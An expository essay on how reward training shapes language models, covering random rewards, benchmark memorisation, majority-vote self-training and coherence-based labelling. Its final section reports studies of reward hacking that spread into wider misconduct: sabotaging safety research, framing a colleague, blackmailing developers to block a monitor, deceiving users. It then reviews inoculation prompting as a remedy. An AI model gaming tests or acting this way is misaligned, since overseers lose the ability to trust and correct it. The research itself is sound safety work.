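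However, the formula gives the same 1.75 when only two answers are correct. It also cannot explain where an improvement comes from. Random rewards give zero push on average, so the average damage is the whole push that true rewards would have given. A strong model loses less because true rewards would have taught it less. At most, this explains why its training is steadier.

### Remembered problems

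Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly for 54.6 per cent of them, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8 per cent. Qwen also answered 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems correctly, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On a newer set of problems, neither model completed any exactly, and Qwen answered only 2 per cent correctly.

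This is strong evidence of memorisation, but it doesn't prove that memorisation caused the gain. To test that, Wu and colleagues randomly generated new arithmetic problems, each with five or ten steps. Exact answers often had many decimal places, so the researchers gave partial rewards for close answers. Qwen improved steadily with accurate rewards, but training with random rewards was unstable and produced no reliable improvement.

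Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with uninformative or wrong rewards. They focused on problems the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which they treated as leaked. Using several methods, they traced the retrieval of the answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. When they replaced part of these layers with the original weights, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98 to 86 per cent. The same change did not affect accuracy on a set of new problems.

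The result supports the idea that training made stored answers easier to retrieve. But Yan and colleagues assumed that problems went from wrong to right because of a leak, when there could be many other reasons. The original model also scored 78 per cent on the leaked MATH-500 problems in this test, so it could already solve many of them before training. In another test, the researchers suppressed the relevant neurons only when a probe detected signs of memorisation. The model still solved 85 per cent of the problems it had got right only after training. It may have retrieved these answers from memories stored elsewhere or produced them without relying on memory.

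### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao and colleagues avoided much of the problem of leaked tests by generating their own arithmetic word problems. They compared two snapshots of one OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, when its developers had begun training it on selected text with more material relevant to such tasks.

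Each snapshot wrote a set of answers, and coin tosses decided the rewards. The researchers then trained both snapshots on both sets, so that both received identical answers with identical rewards. They repeated this 16 times. The table gives scores in per cent and average gains in points.

| Answers from | Learner | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | Earlier snapshot | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
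| Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later snapshot | Earlier snapshot | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later snapshot | Later snapshot | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later snapshot gained more from either set. Both snapshots had the same answers and the same coin tosses, so the difference must come from what their weights already contained. The accuracy of the answers therefore cannot be the whole reason stronger models benefit.

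The best scores alone are misleading. When the later snapshot learned from the earlier one's answers, one run gained 66.5 points, but the average over 16 runs was only 4.5, so the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average. Identifying the best run also requires marking the runs' answers, which uses the information about correctness that the rewards left out. In a wider comparison of 12 snapshots from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. Random rewards can therefore produce large gains on new problems, but not reliably, which makes Wu and colleagues' failure to find a reliable gain less surprising.

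In one experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 per cent. The random problems had no correct answers for training to reinforce, so training must have changed something more general about how the model responds to a maths problem. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that this change might be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers the model could already find.

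Memorisation and a low starting score probably account for much of the original result on Qwen, but memorisation cannot explain gains on newly generated problems. The explanation that best fits the evidence is that random rewards sometimes strengthen a useful habit the model already has. Researchers still dispute how this happens, because experiments on clipping have produced conflicting results and the argument from model strength does not supply a cause.

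Gains from random or wrong rewards are good evidence that a model already had some of its ability before the reward, but they do little to show that it understood correctness, because training would have gone the same way whichever answers were correct. For example, a habit of writing Python can raise a model's score even if nothing in the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

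### How wrong can a reward be?

To test wrong rewards, Shao and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each problem, kept the problems where that answer was wrong, and rewarded outputs that matched it. They suggest that these answers were often close to the truth and came from largely sound reasoning, so the reward reinforced the sound parts too. An output also had to state an answer clearly to earn the reward. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been right. Gupta and Joshi cite another study that built labels from a model's wrong answers, in which 16.4 per cent turned out to be correct because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

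Inverting the reward is much more harmful. When Wu and colleagues penalised every correct answer and rewarded every incorrect one, Qwen's arithmetic quickly collapsed.

Gupta and Joshi use a simple measure of how much a reward reveals about correctness:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers not rewarded).

A perfect checker has a J of 1, a fair coin 0, and an inverted checker −1. In theory, if the checker's errors are random, the policy learns more slowly when J is positive but below 1, only drifts when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative.

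A model can learn a great deal from rewards that contain many errors. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent when no rewards were reversed. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed only 30 per cent, although J was still 0.4. The result therefore depends on more than the information in the reward, even when most of the rewards are right.

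### What does an informative reward add?

Mao and colleagues' earlier snapshot started at 2.5 per cent and gained only 4.3 points on average from random rewards, compared with 79.5 from true rewards. The four runs with true rewards ended between 61.5 and 90.5 per cent. Both kinds of training used the same model and problems, so nearly all of the improvement from true rewards depended on information about which answers were correct.

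Even true rewards added only 0.4 points to the score of a much earlier snapshot, which had seen 34 billion tokens instead of 3,896 billion. The model had to learn something in pretraining before rewards could improve it, but its accuracy was a poor guide to whether it had. Two snapshots that both scored 3.5 per cent before reward training reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs with true rewards.

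Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes its existing solutions more frequent. Shao and colleagues saw their results as support for the second view, at least for the amounts of computation that open-source developers use. A common test gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

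chance of success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Reward training raises the first figure to 95 per cent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5 to 47.5 per cent. With 256 attempts, the pretrained model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, while the trained model solves only the first. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025. Their reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models did better when both had many attempts. On that evidence, reward training made the models more consistent but did not expand the range of problems they could solve.

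The test has several weaknesses. With enough attempts, a model can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Wu and colleagues found that a Llama model got one AIME problem right with faulty reasoning. The result also depends on k, the number of attempts. Language models give almost every text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts the original model would solve every problem, and no training could count as adding an ability. A trained model may also do worse with many attempts only because its answers have become less varied.

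Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems avoid the first of these weaknesses, because a model is unlikely to guess an answer with many decimal places. With accurate rewards, Qwen's ordinary performance rose above the best that the original model achieved in 16 attempts, but Llama's did not. The Qwen result is evidence that reward can take a model beyond what it would normally produce, although 16 attempts is a small sample of what the original model could produce.

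Mao and colleagues' 2026 results look more dramatic but do not settle the question either. If a model had a 2.5 per cent chance of solving each problem on a single attempt, it would solve 92 per cent of them given 100 attempts at each. Training that raised its single-attempt success rate to 90 per cent might only have made its existing solutions more frequent. Mao and colleagues leave a test with many attempts per problem to future work.

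The two views may also be closer than they seem. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time. Before training, the model often got each individual step right but almost never produced the complete solution. Wu and colleagues similarly attribute Qwen's improvement to the transfer of reliable single steps to longer calculations.

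### Learning Go from nothing

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned to play Go without any human games. Its network started with random weights, and the program played against itself, with winning or losing as the only reward. At each move, it used the network to search through possible continuations, and training made the network better at predicting both the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

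Like the networks that learned backflips, this one had no prior grasp of good performance for rewards to bring out, so it is another counterexample to "first understand, then be rewarded". The developers supplied the rules of the game and the search procedure, but the rules only determine which moves are legal and who has won, so the network still had to learn which moves were good.

Language models cannot easily learn in the same way. When two copies of a Go program play each other, one wins however badly they both play, so there is always something to reward. A language model with random weights almost never produces a correct answer. If it chose evenly among 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular four-token answer about once in 10^20 attempts. Every reward would then be zero, and group-relative training would have nothing to compare. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough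 to earn rewards.

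## Can a model's agreement with itself replace a check on correctness?

A model that already gets many answers right can supply its own rewards. The model answers the same question many times, and a program finds the most common answer and rewards every output that gives it. That answer is called a pseudo-label because training treats it as correct although nobody has checked it. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used this method to train models on test questions without the answers. Every vote comes from the same model, whereas several people who agree have at least made separate judgements.

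### A vote on the president

Suppose a model names Clinton as the president in 2006 half the time, Bush 30 per cent of the time and Al Gore 20 per cent of the time. If 100 samples match these proportions, Clinton is the most common answer. The 50 Clinton answers get a reward of 1, the other 50 get 0, and the update makes the model more likely to answer Clinton.

The size of the change depends on the training settings. Suppose each update multiplies the winner's probability by e (about 2.72), then rescales all three probabilities to sum to one. Before rescaling, the values are 1.36 for Clinton, 0.30 for Bush and 0.20 for Gore, which add up to 1.86. Dividing by that sum gives about 73, 16 and 11 per cent. The same formula gives the best policy under a drift penalty when the reward is 1 and β is 1. A penalty measured against the original model throughout training would stop the change there.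 Without one, a second update gives 88, 7 and 5 per cent, and after five updates Clinton is at 99.3 per cent and Bush at 0.4.

If Bush had started at 50 per cent and Clinton at 30, Bush would have risen to 99.3 per cent by the same arithmetic. Given enough samples, the vote strengthens whichever answer starts ahead. With only three samples and ties broken at random, Bush would still win about 28 per cent of the votes when starting at 30 per cent, so the first few samples can change the outcome.

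### What voting achieves

Voting works well when a model's mistakes differ from one another. Suppose a model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and divides the other 60 per cent equally among 20 wrong answers. A single attempt is usually wrong, but a vote among 64 attempts is almost always right. Training on the vote can then teach the model to give in one attempt the answer it previously needed many attempts to identify. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) predicts that this will keep working as long as the vote remains more accurate than single attempts.

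Training a model on its own majority votes often improves its accuracy by a large margin. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, tested this method on 42 combinations of models and benchmarks, and accuracy rose by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some models become more accurate than their original majority votes. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a Qwen maths model whose majority vote among 64 answers was right on 66.4 per cent of MATH-500 before training. After training, its single answers were more accurate than that.

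As with random rewards, part of the gain may come from something other than better mathematics. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that majority-vote training raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 0 to 36.4 per cent. A vote can select only answers that the model produces, so a rise this large from zero suggests that the starting score missed some of what the model could already do.

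### Why a wrong pseudo-label may do little harm

Even when the vote picks a wrong answer, many of the rewards can still be right. Suppose that out of 32 answers, six share a mistake, four are correct and the other 22 are wrong in different ways. The vote rewards the shared mistake, but it correctly gives zero to the 22 other wrong answers, so 69 per cent of the rewards are right. Mehrish and Vascon think this preserves part of the training signal.

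However, the four correct answers to this question also get zero, so the update discourages them as strongly as the 22 wrong answers that get zero, and reinforces only the shared mistake. The benefit disappears almost entirely when the mistakes are concentrated. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 answers share a mistake, ten are correct and four are wrong in other ways, so only those four get the reward they should, which is zero.

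Wilson and colleagues give a better explanation. Each update combines the effects of hundreds of questions on the same weights. If correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction and each wrong label pushes them in a direction of its own, the errors partly cancel. For example, suppose every question contributes one unit in the common direction and five units of error in a direction unrelated to the other errors. The combined error grows only as the square root of the number of questions. With four questions, the common push is 4 units and the combined error is about 10. With 256 questions, the common push is 256 units and the combined error is only about 80.

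To test this, the researchers compared the update from majority votes with the update that true labels would have produced from the same answers. Across five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction on average, within the margin of error. In one batch of training questions, the vote was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the model towards the right answer on an estimated 82 per cent of them. Nearly all of that push came from the other questions in the batch.

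The pattern of the errors mattered more than their number. The researchers measured how well two directions matched on a scale where 1 means identical, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. When they reversed 20 per cent of the true rewards at random, the match stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule, taking the reward from the longest correct answers and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones, the match fell to 0.29. Reversing 31 per cent by this rule brought it slightly below zero.

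Updates based on majority votes and on true labels can point the same way on average and still lead to different results over a whole run. Wilson and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on the same questions using either votes or true labels. After 20 updates, the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true labels. But the accuracy of the majority vote among 64 answers rose from 74.7 per cent to only 77.2 per cent with votes, compared with 84.5 per cent with true labels. Majority-vote training mostly made the model more likely to give its most common answer on the first attempt, and did much less to make that answer correct.

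Training did correct some of the model's mistakes. The researchers did not deliberately train the model on any of the 134 hardest problems, and its majority answer was originally wrong on 66 of them. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as drawing new samples without training would correct. The model must have learned something from other questions that helped with these.

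### How the right answer disappears

Wilson and colleagues drew new questions for each update, whereas test-time training returns to the same questions, so a wrong vote can be reinforced repeatedly. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems through this kind of training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Across three models and two sets of problems, 21.6 per cent of problems lost accuracy, and only 0.7 per cent went from unsolved to solved. The comparison is slightly uneven, because a problem counted as learned only if it started out unsolved. Average accuracy can hide such losses. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent on MATH-500 while losing accuracy on 53.8 per cent of the problems.

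On the problems that went wrong, the right answer was often common at first. It appeared in 41.1 per cent of the Llama model's samples while the winning answer was still changing between updates, and in 3.3 per cent after it had settled. Some decline was inevitable because these were the problems that ended badly, but the model had clearly been able to produce the right answer. Lin and colleagues call the period before the right answer disappears the Correct-Answer Extinction Window. They reduced the damage by giving small rewards to common minority answers and skipping some updates once a disputed vote had settled, among other changes. These changes cut the share of problems on which the Llama model lost accuracy from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent.

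Chance plays a large part in which answer the model settles on. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained models on multiple-choice questions and treated a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95 per cent. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer. The outcome usually depended on a few early samples, drawn while two answers were still close. In a simulated question with two leading answers that were close, the one that started second won 30 per cent of the time. Being correct helps an answer win only to the extent that the model already tends to produce it.

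The vote can also reward an answer that has nothing to do with the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that a model could earn full reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen model that learned to do this on science questions. It correctly worked out that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both questions. Because every sample ended in 0, every sample got the same reward of 1, and training no longer pushed the model away from 0.

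This model could still find the right answers, which appeared in its working, but the reward had trained it to give final answers that didn't follow from that working. Other models show a similar decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply in three Qwen models trained by majority vote on maths problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that training on rewards from the model itself succeeds at first and then collapses.

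The majority answer is wrong more often on harder problems. Before training, the majority answer from Wilson and colleagues' model was wrong on about a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, but on about half of the hardest ones (66 of 134). Shen and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model received the correct reward for 74.8 per cent of its answers on AMC, a school mathematics competition, and for 61.4 per cent on the harder AIME.

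They also trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 2023 AMC questions. After majority-vote training, it solved 49.5 per cent of the questions when given one attempt at each and 50.0 per cent when given 32, so it was giving practically the same answers every time. A second model, trained on the true answers, solved 88.2 and 95.0 per cent. It may have memorised some of those answers, because the test used the training questions. Still, the first model had almost stopped producing alternatives for a later check to pick out.

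### Several copies of the same newspaper

In §258 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary in which he writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. He has only his own impression to judge whether today's sensation is the same as yesterday's. In that case, he says, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so it makes no sense to talk about being right.

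The majority-vote reward has the same defect, because an answer earns it just by being the one the model gives most often. But the diary is a more extreme case, since on Wittgenstein's account nothing could count as a check on its entries. Anyone with a list of presidents can find out that the model is wrong about 2006, so its answer has a standard of correctness, even though the reward doesn't depend on it.

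Wittgenstein's example in §265 is closer. A man who is unsure when a train leaves tries to check his memory by picturing the page of the timetable. Wittgenstein replies that the picture can confirm the time only if the picture can be tested for correctness. Otherwise, the man is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure what it says is true.

Agreement among samples from one model is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement among independent judges, because the samples are not independent. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with and all three give the same answer, that answer has about a 93 per cent chance of being right. If two of them only repeat the first person's answer, the chance stays at 70 per cent.

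But samples can differ from one another because each involves random choices, so a slip in one solution may not appear in the next. Sampling is more like a reporter writing the same story several times from one set of notes. Comparing the versions would reveal a typing error, but not an error in the notes. Voting likewise removes scattered mistakes but strengthens shared ones. The solitary person who counts her notches twice can catch one she skipped while counting, but not one she forgot to cut.

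A language model also learns from text by many people, some of whom checked the facts. If most of them wrote independently that Bush was president, the model's most common answer may reflect their evidence, and a vote over noisy samples can recover that answer. This evidence comes from outside the model, but it entered during pretraining, and taking more samples does not add to it. The writers may not have been independent either, since a thousand pages that repeat the story about the Great Wall could all go back to one mistake.

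### What an outside check changes

Liao and colleagues added evidence from outside the model to the vote. A second model turns each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution gets more weight, for example five votes instead of one. Suppose 50 of 100 solutions share a wrong answer and 30 give the right one. If the check confirms five of the wrong solutions and 15 of the right ones, the wrong answer gets 45 + 25 = 70 votes and the right one gets 15 + 75 = 90, so the right answer wins.

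A small Qwen maths model scored 15.8 per cent on AIME 2024 after ordinary majority-vote training. Adding the second model's judgement without running any code raised the score to 18.3 per cent, and running the code raised it to 20.8 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the total gain is about one and a half problems, although the scores are averages over 16 evaluations.

The effect was much larger on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The original model solved 52.1 per cent of them. Majority-vote training lowered this to 48.6 per cent, but training with a program that checked the logic raised it to 78.5.

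The tool helped because it checked the answers. When the researchers instead let the policy use the interpreter while solving maths problems and then took a vote, the results were worse than with ordinary voting. They suggest that mistakes in using the tool added to mistakes in reasoning. The check was also imperfect. In one test, the second model's verdicts were right only 73.2 per cent of the time. Because the program comes from the solution, it may also repeat a misreading of the question and confirm the wrong answer.

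Shen and colleagues trained a model as a checker using known answers to a separate set of questions. In one comparison, the share of wrong answers the checker accepted fell from 52 per cent before this training to 18 per cent afterwards. A language model can therefore be a poor checker until people supply some labels of right and wrong.

### Labels that predict one another

Agreement across many different questions may be more informative than repeated answers to one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximisation, which uses a pretrained model to label a whole set of claims as true or false. It looks for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict one another. The score is

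score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts.

For example, a model might label four claims: Bush was president in 2006, Clinton was president in 2006, Canberra is the capital of Australia, and Sydney is the capital of Australia. Suppose the labels are true, false, true and false, and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −0.42. If a jumbled set of labels doesn't help the model predict any label from the others, each has a probability of 0.5 and the sum is −2.77. But labelling every claim "true" might be even more predictable, with a probability of 0.95 per label and a sum of −0.21. The method therefore also needs a rule that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true.

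The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Even when all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

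Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels the search found. The table compares these models' accuracy, in per cent, with that of models trained on external labels.

| Task | Outside labels | Trained on outside labels | Trained on the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging school maths solutions | Reference answers | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Judging claims about common misconceptions | Reference answers | 92.0 | 90.9 |
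| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | One person's choices | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | Reference answers | 80.5 | 79.7 |

The result on misconceptions is especially relevant to the worry about the Great Wall. A model that knew only what people often say would have had trouble with that test, so this model seems to have distinguished what is true from what is popular in many cases. Llama's training data is not public, so Wen and colleagues could not rule out that the model had already seen the test. On the third task, the reference was the majority choice of four human judges, so the score of 68.0 measures agreement with those judges. On the last task, the model did much better than people, who were right about 60 per cent of the time.

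The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and compared that assistant with one trained on high-quality human labels. The two scored about the same on average, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding, where the researchers suspect that the human labels were better. A reward model for Claude 4 Opus did the scoring, so the scores are not an independent measure of correctness.

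These results are strong evidence that large pretrained models contain internal information about correctness. Logical consistency alone does not explain them, since an earlier method that searched a model's activations using only consistency reached 63.0 per cent on the misconceptions task, compared with 90.9 for the new one. The new method's labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that this is because the method's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the mistaken labels may fit that understanding too, and a search for coherence would not expose them.

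A model also cannot learn from coherence which standard people have in mind. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to label the better poem in each pair. The method did no better than guessing. The model had its own standard for a good poem, and the unlabelled poems contained no evidence that the sun was supposed to matter. Preference labels could have taught it this, because each one would have favoured the poem that mentioned the sun.

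Wen and colleagues conclude that their method can bring out only concepts that are already salient to the model. They propose using it with human-written principles, such as a rule about what counts as harmless. The model would label which responses follow the rule, and people would still have to check that it applies the rule as they intended.

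## Does what a model already regards as wrong change what reward teaches it?

A checker gives an output the same reward whether the instructions allowed or forbade it. If reward alone determined what a model learns, a rewarded behaviour would spread to new situations in the same way however people had described it to the model beforehand. Researchers can test this by rewarding one behaviour under two descriptions and comparing what the resulting models do in new situations.

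Studies of this question have mostly used reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model rewarded for writing code that passes certain tests may find a way to pass them without solving the problem. Most people would call this cheating, and the human writing a model is pretrained on probably contains that judgement many times.

### From shortcuts to wider misconduct

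In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned such shortcuts during the company's own reinforcement learning on programming tasks. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded them for any of this. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds.

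MacDiarmid and colleagues also trained models with a system prompt, an instruction placed before each task, saying that the shortcuts were acceptable. These models still learned the shortcuts but did not develop the wider misconduct. This prevented the misconduct more reliably than the other remedies in the study.

Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison on a public model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail. The system prompt contained hints about the available shortcuts. In some runs it also stated that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as "aligned behavior in this case".

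Jose and Stastny then measured misconduct unrelated to programming tests. In one scenario, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In another, it could use blackmail to stop its developers from installing a system to monitor it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also held conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and graded the results on eight measures, such as whether the model deceived a user unprompted. They averaged the results from the two scenarios and the eight measures into one score.

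Misconduct rose as the models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Models trained with prompts that permitted hacking also hacked, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to hack. How much hacking led to other misconduct therefore depended on how the prompt described hacking.

In one replication, however, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute trained other public models and found no measurable benefit from permission. A prompt that asked the model to hack even led to the highest average rate of misconduct. They acknowledge that misconduct was rare in most of their tests and that the margins of error were wide, so their result is weak evidence against the effect.

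### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. Two papers introduced it in October 2025. Both used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses and receives no reward. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

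They also trained the model on code with security flaws, which normally causes emergent misalignment. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the examples greatly reduced the misalignment, and the model still learned to write the flawed code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on programs that passed the visible test but failed on other inputs. Asking for such programs in the training prompts made the models less likely to write them later. One Qwen model did better after training than before with two of the four prompts tested, even though every training example was a program of this kind.

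Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training usually inoculated better. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tested, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

### "I cheat" or "I do what was allowed"

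The leading interpretation is that rewarding a model for taking a shortcut strengthens the model's existing understanding of that behaviour. A model that represents the shortcut as cheating becomes more inclined to cheat in general, while one that represents it as allowed by the instructions becomes more inclined to do what instructions allow.

Suppose a model has one weight for acts that count as cheating and another for acts the instructions allow. Each weight adds to the log odds of any act of its kind, and both start at zero. The model starts with a 1 per cent chance of framing a colleague. Rewarding a forbidden shortcut raises the cheating weight to 3. Framing a colleague is also cheating, so its odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and its probability goes from 1 to about 17 per cent. Rewarding a permitted shortcut instead raises the other weight to 3 and leaves the cheating weight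 at zero. The model then takes the shortcut just as readily when the prompt allows it, but the instructions don't allow framing a colleague, so that probability stays at 1 per cent.

Permission can't be the whole explanation, because "You are a malicious, evil assistant" doesn't permit anything. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the behaviour less surprising. In imitation training, the push towards a response is one minus the probability that the model already gives it. If a prompt raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and there is much less pressure to change the model's character. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a researcher on Wichers and colleagues' project gives a similar explanation, in which the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so the examples do not strengthen a "reward hacking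 persona".

One of Wichers and colleagues' own results fits this explanation poorly. None of their prompts made the Qwen model hack before training, yet some inoculated it well. The prompts may still have made hacks more likely, but not common enough to appear in samples.

### Or is it only the wording?

A simpler interpretation is that the model ties its new behaviour to the wording of the training prompt. Researchers remove that prompt before testing, so the misconduct seems to have gone, but it would return if they put the prompt back.

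In the example with weights, training would raise the weight on the permission sentence, so the chance of framing a colleague would be 1 per cent without the sentence and 17 per cent with it. If the model had instead learned to do what is allowed, the chance would be 1 per cent with or without the sentence, because permission to pass tests by a shortcut does not cover framing anyone. The two interpretations therefore lead to different predictions only when the sentence is present.

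*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows why a test without the prompt is not enough to tell the two interpretations apart. Two Qwen models hacked nearly every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. The study concludes that the behaviour depended on the prompt and was not deeply internalised. The drop is good news for a developer who wants to prevent hacking, but both interpretations predict it.

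Several experiments on imitation training favour the wording interpretation. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched details of Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the training format. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most versions of the model did so at most 1 per cent of the time without the prompt, but nearly always with it. Some versions also gave their name as Hitler when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If they had learned to do what the instructions allowed, they would not have done this when the prompt forbade it.

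This result also depended on the wording of the training prompt. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt closely matched the original. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat the two results as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that fixed prompts with no connection to the behaviour can also stop it from spreading. When they replaced a single fixed inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, the desired behaviour often recovered, but so did the unwanted behaviour. They conclude that wording accounts for part of the effect in at least some experiments, and that the size of this part varies.

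### Evidence that meaning matters

How well these prompts work depends on what they say. Tan and colleagues tried a placebo that closely resembled one of their successful prompts but left out the statement that the code often contained a subtle error. It did not prevent emergent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to use a particular programming language, worked much worse than prompts that asked for hacks.

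Tan and colleagues also changed what a prompt meant to a model without changing its words. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish. When "You are Bob" preceded each of these answers, the model learned to use capitals but mostly did not learn to use Spanish when the prompt was absent, much as if the prompt had mentioned Spanish. The words "You are Bob" have nothing to do with Spanish, so their effect must have come from the association the model had learned. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals, and it is unclear why.

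Later results suggest that the contrast between wording and meaning may be too simple. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token to mark the context in which a model learned to misbehave. On one set of questions, the rate of misaligned answers was 21 per cent by default and 51 per cent when the system prompt mentioned quarantine. Prompts that negated the original instruction often triggered misbehaviour, which suggests the meaning of the whole sentence had little effect on the model. But English synonyms for the invented token, which share none of its wording, often triggered it too.

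*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It compared the internal states that different prompts produced in Qwen models. The closer a prompt's state was to the state during training, the more strongly the prompt brought the behaviour back. Similarity between internal states predicted this better than similarity in wording or general meaning. The model may therefore tie the behaviour to its own representation of the situation, which can put a sentence and its negation close together. The study reports a correlation and did not change the internal states to test whether the behaviour would also change.

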